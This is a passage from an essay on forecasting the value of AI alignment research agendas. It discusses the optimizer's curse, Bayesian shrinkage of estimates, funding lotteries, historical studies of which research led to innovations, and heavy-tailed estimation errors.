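His main reason is that projects have many side effects, and a project that is far better at its main task is unlikely to be that much better in every other way. In his example, charity A does 1,000 units of good per dollar through its main work, and charity B does 1 unit. A's side effects are worth 10, 40 and −20 units, and B's are worth 0.5, 6.5 and −1. With side effects included, A does 1,030 units of good per dollar and B does 7, so A is about 147 times as effective as B, rather than 1,000 times.

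A reply, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), questions whether side effects should be added. If total impact I is direct impact D multiplied by a side-effect factor F, then

E[I] = E[D · F] = E[D] · E[F]

The last step requires D and F to be uncorrelated. If F also has the same average for both charities, a thousandfold difference in expected direct impact remains a thousandfold difference in expected total impact. Alignment agendas probably have some side effects that add to their direct impact and others that multiply it. Training researchers is closer to an addition, because an agenda can do it even if its main idea fails. A good reputation multiplies the value of an agenda's methods when it persuades AI companies to adopt them.

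Even where side effects add up, they may not change what a funder should do. In Tomasik's example, they lower the ratio between the charities but raise the difference from 999 to 1,023 units per dollar, so moving a dollar from B to A does slightly more good than it would without them. Tomasik agrees that donors should still pick the best charities, and wants them to see more value in other people's work.

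He also argues that further study tends to shrink extreme ratios. If one charity has an expected value of almost zero and another has 1,000, study will almost certainly move the first away from zero, either up or down. But he concedes that a donor choosing now should go by the current expected values, since the first charity is as likely to turn out harmful as beneficial, and that study can only increase the ratio between two charities that start out equal. Across a whole set of agendas, correctly used information still spreads expected values apart on average, so the argument applies to particular extreme comparisons and not to predicted skew in general.

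### Two attempts to trace value backwards

In the 1960s, two US agencies studied which research had led to useful technology. For the Department of Defense's Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft. They looked for science and technology that earlier systems had not used and traced it back to "events", in which somebody had a new idea and tested it. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events. In 61% of them, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on applications had defined the problem.

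The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study that suggested the opposite. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules. About 70% of the key events behind them were research done for scientific understanding, without special regard to its application. Such research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites, which computer makers used for memory, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends in the early 1950s.

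The two studies looked back over different periods. The Hindsight teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War, which gave them about 20 years. Their report says that some undirected basic research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon system, while basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine. In TRACES, 70% of the research done for understanding and 38% of the research aimed at an application took place at least 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would have excluded it.

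The different time spans don't fully explain why the studies' results differ. The Hindsight teams compared each system with its predecessor, so science that both generations used didn't count. The TRACES investigators chose new civilian technologies, and each team classified events by its own judgement. Each study also favoured the kind of research that its sponsor paid for. The two studies don't settle how much credit basic research deserves.

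Past projects provide some evidence about foresight. At least three began after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but all three needed more research. For one of them, the Lance missile, about 41% of the events came after development had started. The investigators also looked at several important scientific contributions from people outside the recognised experts. In each case, other researchers knew about the approach and disagreed sharply about its merit, and the person pursuing it had to leave the group and find new funding. The report recommends that every field have several sources of funding. However, these cases include only approaches that proved useful, so we can't use them to estimate how often sceptical colleagues were right.

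### Ex post value needs a date and a rule for credit

The disagreement between the studies also affects what we mean by an agenda's value in hindsight. Maxwell's theory had produced no radio industry by 1885 but a large one by 1939. An assessment of an agenda five years after it ends may therefore be only a better-informed forecast. If researchers test early ratings of agendas against such assessments, they will tend to reward judges who favour quick results.

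Credit is also hard to assign. Most of the systems in Hindsight used at least 100 to 150 recent advances, which made one another more useful. The investigators had hoped to calculate the return on research spending but failed, partly because they couldn't divide the value among so many contributions.

Suppose three agendas are all needed for a result worth 100. One rule credits each agenda with what would be lost without it, so each gets 100 and the credits add up to 300. Another rule divides the result equally, so each gets about 33. A fourth agenda that independently produces 60 ranks below each of them under the first rule and above each of them under the second. The ranking therefore depends on the rule, even though everyone agrees about what happened.

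*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* questions whether impact can sensibly be assigned to individuals, though its author later softened some of the conclusions. A funder can avoid most of this problem by asking what would change if she supported one agenda instead of another. The problem is more serious for anyone who claims that the top 1% of agendas produced most of a field's value.

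### Funding many agendas and drawing lots

If nobody can identify the winners in advance, it is natural to fund many agendas at once. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that indirect effects give more reason to value the variety of things people do. When agendas look equally good, spreading the money raises expected value only if returns diminish. If an agenda's value grows with the square root of its funding, dividing a budget equally among 16 agendas yields four times as much value as giving it all to one. But splitting the budget may leave too little for an agenda that needs a minimum sum to achieve anything.

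Another recommendation is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some exploratory grants this way since 2013.

Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions*, give a reason for lotteries that holds even if reviewers judge proposals well. In their model, scientists decide how much time to spend on a proposal based on the value of their idea, and the funder supports the proposals that reviewers rank highest. The competition helps sort the ideas, but it uses time that applicants could have spent on research. Gross and Bergstrom find that the lost time can be worth about as much as the research the grants pay for, especially when few applicants win.

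A simplified version shows why. Suppose the expected values of ideas are spread evenly from 0 to 100, writing a proposal takes everyone the same effort, and there is enough money to fund the best tenth.

1. The weakest winning idea is worth 90. If winning cost less than 90 in research time, people with slightly worse ideas would compete too, and the standard would rise until it did cost 90.
2. Winning ideas are worth 95 on average, so the net gain is 5 per grant.
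3. Suppose instead that the best half qualify for a draw and each has a one-in-five chance. The weakest qualifying idea is worth 50, so its owner would give up at most 10 to enter.
4. The five entrants per grant lose 50 between them. The winning ideas are worth 75 on average, so the net gain is 25.
5. If everyone can enter the draw without writing a proposal, the winning ideas are worth 50 on average and nobody loses any time. The net gain is 50.

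The draw open to everyone does best here, but that depends on how skewed the expected values are. The net gain per grant is the average amount by which ideas above the bar exceed it. With a heavy tail, that average grows as the bar rises. Suppose expected values are log-normal with a log standard deviation of 1, and the median idea is worth 1. The net gain is then 2.8 for a contest that funds the best tenth, 1.8 for a draw among the best half, and 1.6 for a draw among everyone. On these assumptions, the case for lotteries holds only if predicted skew is small, so it can't also be evidence that the skew is small.

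The simplified version assumes perfect reviewers and applicants who care only about the research. Gross and Bergstrom also consider reviewers who make mistakes and scientists who want grants for promotion or prestige. Such scientists will spend even more time competing, and a programme with few grants can then do science more harm than good. This happens in the first contest above if the personal rewards of a grant are worth more than 5.

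### Hits-based giving

A funder can expect most of her grants to fail and still think she can choose well. In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares philanthropy to venture capital, where a few successes make up for many failures. He is willing to accept a 90% chance of failure if the expected value is high enough. He doesn't want to require strong evidence or expert agreement, because that would rule out some of the best opportunities. He instead looks for important problems that others neglect, and for unusually capable people to work on them.

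One of his examples is the contraceptive pill, whose development the philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded in the 1950s. TRACES followed the same invention back through much earlier research. Other scientists had already resolved part of the uncertainty by the time McCormick decided to fund the pill. Her success suggests that a funder can sometimes recognise an opportunity once the groundwork exists, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have picked out that groundwork in advance.

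A high failure rate doesn't show that a funder lacks skill. If 1% of available projects would succeed and 10% of the ones she funds do, she is choosing ten times as well as chance, even though most of her grants fail. But her skill is hard to check. Over 20 grants, a funder with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of at least one success, and a funder with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance. One famous success is therefore weak evidence that a funder chooses well.

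### The ideas nobody proposed

The main reply to the pessimistic view is that most evidence of unpredictability comes from projects that had already passed some selection. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* points out that people rarely try programmes they expect to work poorly, and rarely test obviously good ones, such as giving food to starving people. Failure to predict which of the remaining programmes will succeed is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems.

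The size of this effect can be calculated. Estimate accuracy, written ρ, is the correlation between estimated and true value. Suppose ρ is 0.7 across all the agendas that anyone might think of, both quantities follow bell curves, and researchers propose only the tenth with the highest estimates. The estimates of the proposed agendas vary much less, with a standard deviation u of about 0.41 times the original. The correlation among them is

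ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²) ≈ 0.37

The estimates explain 49% of the variance in value among all possible agendas, but only about 14% among those proposed. A reviewer could therefore seem nearly unable to tell which proposals are best, even when using the same judgement that had ruled out thousands of bad ideas.

For example, according to the essay, the charity evaluator GiveWell considered about 400 charities and recommended 10, of which only one was still on its list when the essay appeared. GiveWell had mostly lowered its estimates of how effective the others were, and doesn't seem to have found that any of them did harm or almost no good. It may therefore have chosen the shortlist well, even though its order didn't last.

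Commenters on the essay argued about a harder case, the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. The essay's author said that its benefits were obvious and that it was funded immediately. A commenter replied that Alan Turing took up the German naval Enigma code because "no one else was doing anything about it". Both can be right, since the value of codebreaking was clear early on but the value of working on naval Enigma was much less clear.

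This reply is limited because a funder chooses among the proposals she receives, so the relevant accuracy for her is 0.37, not 0.7. She also cannot assume that the ideas nobody proposed were all bad. People seldom learn what an agenda they dismissed would have achieved, though they can find out that one they pursued was a mistake.

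## The view that estimates are useful but too high for the top choice

An estimate accuracy of 0.37 is low, but a funder with nothing better to go on would still do better by following such estimates than by picking at random. On this middle view, she should use the estimates to choose an agenda but expect it to be worth less than she estimated.

### Why the highest estimate disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average zero if the analyst repeated the work many times. The recommended option will still be worth less, on average, than its estimate. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

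In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment grows with the number of options. It reaches about two standard deviations for 30 options, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

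Muehlhauser defines an option's true value as the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. An agenda with a high true value can still fail through bad luck. The curse is a separate shortfall, which comes from errors in the estimate.

The proof is short. Write μ for true values and V for estimates. Let b be the option that is really best and c the one with the highest estimate. Then

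E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c]

The first step holds because c has the highest estimate, the second because the estimate of b is unbiased, and the third because no option is better than b. So the average estimate of the chosen option is at least as high as its average true value. It is strictly higher whenever errors can change which option has the highest estimate.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with equal gaps between their true values, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment look too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures.

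| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment as first published | Corrected expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the gap is as large as the standard deviation of the errors, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times out of four. On average, her chosen option still turns out worse than she estimated by about half a standard deviation.

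The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the analyst may be making good decisions but is wrong to believe the predicted payoff. He focuses on plans that contain many later choices. Suppose a funder pays for ten pilot projects and will choose between two follow-ups to each. If the follow-ups are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the higher of the two estimates will be too high by 0.56 on average. Averaging over the ten pilots doesn't remove this error, because all ten choices bias the funder's forecast upward.

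### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, the distribution of value one expects among options of that kind before looking at any of them. Suppose the true values of agendas follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. Each estimate V is the true value μ plus an independent error, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of μ given V is proportional to

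exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) · exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

The combined exponent is quadratic in μ, so the result is another bell curve, with its mean at the peak. At the peak, the derivative of the exponent is zero:

(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ²

Solving for μ gives the adjusted estimate:

posterior mean = m + k(V − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The factor k is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between agendas. It determines how far each estimate should move back toward the prior mean, an adjustment called shrinkage. If k is one half, each estimate should move halfway, and if nearly all of the variance is error, each should move almost all the way.

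If the prior is right, a funder who chooses the agenda with the highest shrunken estimate won't be disappointed on average. One reader of Muehlhauser's post wondered whether the shrunken estimates would have the same problem as the raw ones. The two kinds of estimate are unbiased in different senses. The raw estimates are unbiased for a given true value, so agendas worth 1 get estimates that average 1. But a funder knows the estimates and not the true values, so she needs agendas with an estimate of 1 to have true values that average 1. The shrunken estimates have this second property if the prior is right.

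### How much a funder still gains by choosing

Suppose a funder compares 20 agendas, and the agendas' true values and the errors in the funder's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. Value is measured relative to the average agenda, so a random choice is worth 0 on average.

1. The highest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.87. This is the average value of the best agenda.
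2. The estimates vary more than the true values because they include errors. Their standard deviation is √(1 + 1), or 1.41, so the highest estimate averages 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.
3. Here k is 1/2, so the agenda with the highest estimate has an average true value of 1.32.

The funder expects 2.64 and gets half of it. But she also gets 71% of what she would have gained with perfect knowledge, and 71% is the accuracy of her estimates. This follows from the definition of estimate accuracy as the correlation between V and μ:

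ρ = τ/√(τ² + σ²), so k = ρ²

If e is the average highest draw from a standard bell curve, the highest estimate is on average e√(τ² + σ²) above the mean. Multiplying this by k gives how far the chosen agenda's true value is above the mean on average, which is ρτe. The best agenda is on average τe above the mean, so the funder gets a fraction ρ of the best possible gain.

If errors are three times as large, ρ falls to 0.32. The highest estimate averages 5.90, while the true value of the chosen agenda averages 0.59. Her forecast is ten times too high, but her choice still achieves about a third of the possible gain. The rule assumes that errors and values both follow bell curves. High estimates are less reliable if extreme errors are more common than extreme values.

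The rule doesn't depend on the number of agendas. With 100 agendas and errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 3.55, while the true value of the agenda chosen averages 1.77 and that of the best agenda averages 2.51. The overestimate is larger than with 20 agendas, but the agenda chosen is better on average, so considering fewer agendas doesn't solve the problem.

These figures also show why a funder who took estimates literally would undervalue careful evaluation. Suppose further study reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 3 to 1. The true value of her choice more than doubles, from 0.59 to 1.32. But the top estimate falls from 5.90 to 2.64, so she may think the study has reduced the value by more than half.

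If value is log-normal, the same formula applies to its logarithm, and the corrections can be much larger. In the earlier example, the value of agendas has a log standard deviation of 2, and the judge can predict a quarter of the log-variance. If her raw estimates are unbiased on the log scale, an agenda at the 90th percentile of her estimates looks about 167 times as valuable as one with the median estimate. After shrinkage, its expected value is only about 3.6 times as high. That is still a good reason to prefer it, but a much weaker one than a 167-fold difference would be.

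### Estimates with different amounts of noise

If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agendas share one prior, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, but unequal noise can reverse it. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A speculative agenda has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 4, and a better-understood one has an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1. For the first, k is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the estimate shrinks to 1.6. For the second, k is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the estimate shrinks to 3.2. The better-understood agenda therefore has twice the expected value of the speculative one.

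A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box was labeled 50, and its label was accurate to within a coin. Nine others had labels that could be wrong by almost 20 coins, and the highest of these was 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, and the commenter had generated their labels by adding random errors to that number.

How far to shrink an estimate depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences in value, not just on the size of the errors. Speculative agendas may be harder to judge, but they may also vary more in true value. If their true values have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, k for the speculative agenda rises to 0.5. Its estimate then shrinks only to 4, and it is ahead again.

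### Regression to the mean

Cases chosen for an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme when measured again, which is called regression to the mean. Toby Ord gives a standard example in a comment on GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). If someone scores 150 on one IQ test, we should expect a lower score on a second, because the population average is 100 and some of the first score was probably luck. If the correlation between the two tests is 0.9, the expected second score is 145.

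The optimizer's curse comes from the same mathematics as regression to the mean, but it is a different effect. Regression to the mean works in both directions and doesn't require anyone to make a decision. In the example with 20 agendas, the lowest estimate averages −2.64 and that agenda's true value averages −1.32, so the worst-looking agenda is usually less bad than it seems. The optimizer's curse is the disappointment that results from choosing the agenda with the highest estimate. A funder who chose an agenda for reasons unrelated to its estimate would not be subject to the curse, though extreme estimates would still regress to the mean.

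A second evaluation of a funded agenda will therefore tend to be less favourable than the first, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the two evaluations in the example have independent errors, the average rating of the chosen agenda falls from 2.64 to 1.32. A funder who didn't expect this might conclude that the agenda had got worse, or that its founders had misled her.

### What happened to the estimate for bednets

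A ranking of health programmes shows how large the correction can be. In 2006, the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* compared the cost-effectiveness of about a hundred interventions, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. A DALY is roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, ranked eighth, at 90 DALYs averted per $1,000.

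GiveWell has since studied bednets in much more detail. 80,000 Hours calculates that GiveWell's 2022 estimates imply about 6 DALYs averted per $1,000, a fifteenth of the original figure. GiveWell still rated the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes the nets, among its most cost-effective charities. The original ranking therefore identified a very good option but greatly overstated its value.

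The curse can't explain all of this fall. 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to errors in the earlier estimate, and some to donors having already taken the best opportunities. The new estimate of 6 is also well below the original dataset's mean of 23 and hardly above its median of 5, whereas shrinkage moves a high estimate towards the average but not past it. If bednets are still among the best options at 6, many of the other original estimates were probably too high as well. That would be a general bias towards optimism, in addition to the curse. GiveWell's experience supports this, since its staff found more unwarranted optimism in cost-effectiveness estimates the further they looked into them.

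The estimate for deworming fell further. It was originally 333 DALYs averted per $1,000, but investigators later found many errors in it, and GiveWell's 2022 model put deworming at about the same cost-effectiveness as bednets. 80,000 Hours describes the fall as about tenfold, but its own figures imply more than fiftyfold. GiveWell thinks deworming probably has little effect, with a small chance of greatly raising children's later incomes. It has removed deworming from its list of top charities, which now requires more robust evidence.

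Errors are large even in global health, where researchers can run randomised trials. The economist Eva Vivalt found that a typical study of a development programme differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. Part of that difference reflects real variation, because programmes work better in some places than others.

### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky wrote the 2011 GiveWell post several years before his essay on hits-based giving. In it, he criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses, check that the result seems as likely to be too low as too high, and treat it as the expected value of a donation. Some of them argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else.

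One of his examples is a choice between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, but someone who took the averages literally would choose the first restaurant. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate avoided this mistake by treating each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

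BeerAdvocate's method is the shrinkage formula in another form. If individual reviews of the same beer have a variance of s², the average of v reviews has an error variance of s²/v, and

k = τ²/(τ² + s²/v) = v/(v + s²/τ²)

The ten extra reviews stand for s²/τ², the variance of single reviews divided by the variance of quality between beers. Karnofsky points out that the site didn't justify choosing 10 over 1 or 100. He believed the site had once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones in the ranking when it lowered the number.

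Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for charities. Karnofsky used the result to analyse extravagant claims. Suppose the value of a person's possible actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that one action is worth X. The estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Then k is 1/(1 + X²), and the adjusted value is

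X/(X² + 1)

This is just under 1/X, so the adjusted value falls as the estimate rises. An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. A donor who instead allowed a 99.99% chance that the estimate was completely wrong would still value the action at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X does. Karnofsky concludes that ad hoc discounts can look very cautious and still be far too small.

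The surprising part of this result depends on assuming that errors grow in proportion to the claim and that the prior gives very large values almost no probability. If both values and errors are log-normal with the same log standard deviation, an estimate of 100 times the median should be adjusted down to a typical value of 10 times the median, and an estimate of 10,000 times to 100 times. Larger claims then still imply larger values, though much smaller ones than claimed. Ord objected that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for such cases. Karnofsky thought a log-normal one more reasonable than Ord did, and said that most of his argument didn't depend on it.

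Ord also pointed out that this is an argument against using unadjusted figures to calculate expected value, not against maximising it. Karnofsky's later willingness to accept a 90% chance of failure is likewise compatible with his earlier position, because a funder may know the odds of a risky project fairly well, while the estimate for an apparently safe one may rest on guesses.

Karnofsky also worried that if donors took estimates literally, charities could attract money by announcing ambitious programmes and saying little about how they carried them out. The founders of an alignment agenda would have a similar reason to keep their plans vague.

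He trusted conclusions more when several unrelated lines of argument supported them. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for true values and 3 for the error in one researcher's rating, so that k is 0.1. If nine researchers make independent errors of that size, the standard deviation of the error in their average rating is 1, and k rises to 0.5. But if the researchers share half of their error variance because they rely on the same assumptions, k rises only to about 0.17. Support from nine researchers who learned about an agenda from the same essay may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than support from one.

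### The dispute over priors

To use the shrinkage formula, a funder needs values for m, τ and σ. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't provide them for charities. A prior for a deworming charity might be based on other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and nobody had the average for any of these groups. The same problem arises for an alignment agenda, which could be grouped with computer science agendas or with attempts to make dangerous technologies safe. The average value of the work in these two groups could be very different.

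The spread of the prior matters as much as its mean. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry took an estimate that certain charities save a life for $100, and assumed this put them in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a charity at the centre of the distribution saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, it saves a life for about $260. Barry thought the size of this spread was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, another organisation that recommended charities.

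Karnofsky's solution was to rely on intuition. He thought his brain combined information from many reference classes, and that a formula containing only what he could name and justify would be less accurate. He conceded that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

Chris Smith, who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, thinks this view puts too much trust in the mathematics. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), published on the website Coverage Critic, he accepts that the curse is a serious problem but denies that a prior usually solves it. The Bayesian correction may work well for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of how each option turned out, but most funders of speculative work have neither.

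He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. A wrong-way reduction is a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one, usually by requiring something nobody has.

1. Some probabilities rest on experience, such as the odds of a coin toss. Others are what he calls hazy. If an atheist puts the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 2%, he probably can't explain why he didn't say 4% or 0.5%.
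2. Different people's hazy probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude. Chris Smith's own guess that whole-brain emulation will arrive in his lifetime moves from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and he settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.
3. A prior for speculative work consists of hazy judgements like these, so correcting hazy estimates with it adds another guess.
4. Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't help in general, because not knowing the probabilities is different from knowing that they are equal.
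5. Intuition isn't a prior either. Anyone who could draw the distribution could do the calculation, so Karnofsky's claim that a formal calculation is rarely reasonable suggests that he has no such distribution in mind.

Chris Smith concludes that Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking and calling it Bayesian. Smith recommends evaluating an option with several models, learning more about the subject, and funding work whose results people can observe soon. He admits that he has no formula to replace the one he criticises.

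A common reply is that nobody can avoid having a prior. Chris Smith quotes Nate Soares, who holds that people have to turn all their uncertainty into a degree of belief to act. The formula supports a narrower version of this. A funder who leaves out the prior and ranks agendas by their raw estimates is assuming k = 1, an extreme value that is correct only if the estimates contain no error or agendas vary without limit. But this reply works only against someone who uses explicit estimates to choose, and Smith would rather not rely on them so heavily.

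A rough prior can also be good enough. In the example with 20 agendas, the correct k is 0.5. A funder who wrongly uses 0.8 will predict 2.11 for an agenda worth 1.32 on average. That is too high, but closer than the raw estimate of 2.64. She chooses the same agenda with either k, because the errors are equally large across agendas.

When the noise is unequal, the prior can change the decision, but the funder may not need to know it precisely. In the example of the speculative agenda with an estimate of 8 and the better-understood one with an estimate of 4, the two are equal after shrinkage if

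8τ²/(τ² + 16) = 4τ²/(τ² + 1)

which gives τ² = 14, or τ ≈ 3.7. As long as the funder is confident that the true values of agendas have a smaller standard deviation than that, she should choose the better-understood one. The prior mean matters too. If τ is 2, the speculative agenda wins once the average agenda is worth more than about 2.7. When reasonable priors fall on both sides of such a threshold, the calculation can't settle the choice, and Chris Smith's objection has its full force.

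Karnofsky rejected the argument that someone with a very weak prior can take rough estimates more or less literally. Even a wide prior matters when the estimate is rougher still. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and an estimate of 100 has an error of 30, k is only 0.1 and the estimate shrinks to 10.

Karnofsky's readers disagreed about how much to rely on explicit calculation. One commenter, Jonah S., argued that the true expected values of philanthropic projects may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to differences of that size. Amodei replied that calculations can inform a decision but are rarely decisive. He had meant his formula to show that raw estimates mislead, and thought it was much harder to use for precise computation. He added that people tend to forget the caveats once they write numbers down.

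A funder can also estimate k before the agendas produce results. Suppose two groups rate the same set of agendas with equally large but independent errors. The covariance between their ratings is τ², because only the true values are common to both, and the variance of each group's ratings is τ² + σ². The correlation is therefore τ²/(τ² + σ²), or k. If the correlation is 0.25, a funder should shrink each group's estimates by three quarters, and the estimate accuracy ρ is √0.25, or 0.5. Statisticians use the same idea in hierarchical models, which estimate the prior from the whole set of options.

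This partly answers the complaint that the necessary data don't exist, but it works only if the errors in the ratings are independent. Alignment researchers read one another's work and often share assumptions. If two groups both assume that future AI systems will resemble current ones, their ratings can agree even where both are wrong, and the calculated k will be too high.

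## Whether errors in the estimates are more extreme than the differences in value

The shrinkage formula moves every estimate towards the prior mean by the same proportion, whether the estimate is slightly above average or enormous. That is right if values and errors both follow bell curves. But an enormous estimate is probably close to the truth if extreme values are more common than extreme errors, and probably a mistake if extreme errors are more common.

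This is the first point on which the three views differ. Anyone who expects the best agendas to stand out early assumes that agendas differ in value by more than evaluators' worst errors. The pessimistic view is strongest if those errors are larger than the differences in value. On the middle view, the errors are about as large as the differences, so a funder should discount estimates of every size by a similar proportion.

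### What an estimate of 10 is worth

The table gives an agenda's expected true value for several estimates, with an average agenda worth 0. The thin-tailed quantities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed ones follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks similar in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. About one value in 1,000 exceeds 10, which practically never happens with a bell curve.

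| Estimate | Only values heavy-tailed | Both thin-tailed | Only errors heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 19.8 | 10 | 0.2 |

An estimate of 10 can come from an agenda worth about 10 and a small error, or from an ordinary agenda and an error of about 10. When only values are heavy-tailed, errors of 10 practically never happen, so a funder can expect the agenda to be worth almost 10. When only errors are heavy-tailed, she should expect it to be worth little more than an ordinary agenda. She should then prefer an agenda she rates at 2 to one she rates at 20, even though both estimates are equally noisy.

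If values and errors are heavy-tailed in the same way, an agenda with an estimate of 10 has an expected value of 5, but only about one such agenda in nine is worth between 3 and 7. Most of the others are worth either nearly 10 or nearly nothing, and the two are equally likely. A second evaluation with an independent error would usually show which is true, so further study is especially valuable in this case.

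### Evidence from search engines and laboratories

The values of proposed changes to Microsoft's search engine Bing seem to be heavy-tailed, while the errors in estimating them are not. Engineers test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with other users (A/B testing). An average test involves about 20 million people, so its errors closely follow a bell curve.

In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) calculated how much to shrink the results of a typical Bing test. Their figures imply that an estimated improvement of 0.054% in a key performance measure should shrink to 0.01%, but an estimate of 0.081% should shrink only to 0.05%. Raising the estimate by half therefore raises the expected improvement fivefold. They cite evidence of similar heavy tails at Facebook and eBay.

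But even careful measurements can contain extreme errors. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If the errors were normally distributed with the reported uncertainties, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard deviations in fewer than one in a million comparisons. The actual rate was 2% in medicine and 12% in studies where several laboratories measured the same thing. Those laboratories didn't know the expected answer or one another's results, so wishful thinking and selective publication can't explain their disagreements.

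Bailey attributes such errors to mistakes and to causes that nobody had thought of. For example, during the Large Electron Positron collider's first five years, physicists there didn't realise that current leaking from a local railway was affecting their measurements of a particle's mass.

People who rate alignment agendas have no instruments to calibrate and few past cases for comparison, so they are probably no better than physicists at avoiding extreme errors. But Bailey compared errors with the uncertainty scientists had reported, not with the differences between the things they measured. An error ten times larger than expected may still be unimportant if agendas differ a thousandfold in value.

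### Why stricter selection can stop helping

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proved a theorem that makes the pessimistic case precise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. In the theorem, an estimate is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X, and a funder accepts only agendas whose estimates are at least t. Thomas and Kwa assume the following.

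- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, the reason is almost always that one of them is very large by itself. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > t)/P(X > t) approaches 2 as t grows. Log-normal distributions have this property.
- Extreme values are much rarer than extreme errors. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0.

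Under these conditions,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

If the funder selects only agendas whose estimated value is high enough, those agendas are worth no more, on average, than agendas chosen at random. The proof divides agendas into four groups by true value and shows what each group contributes to the average.

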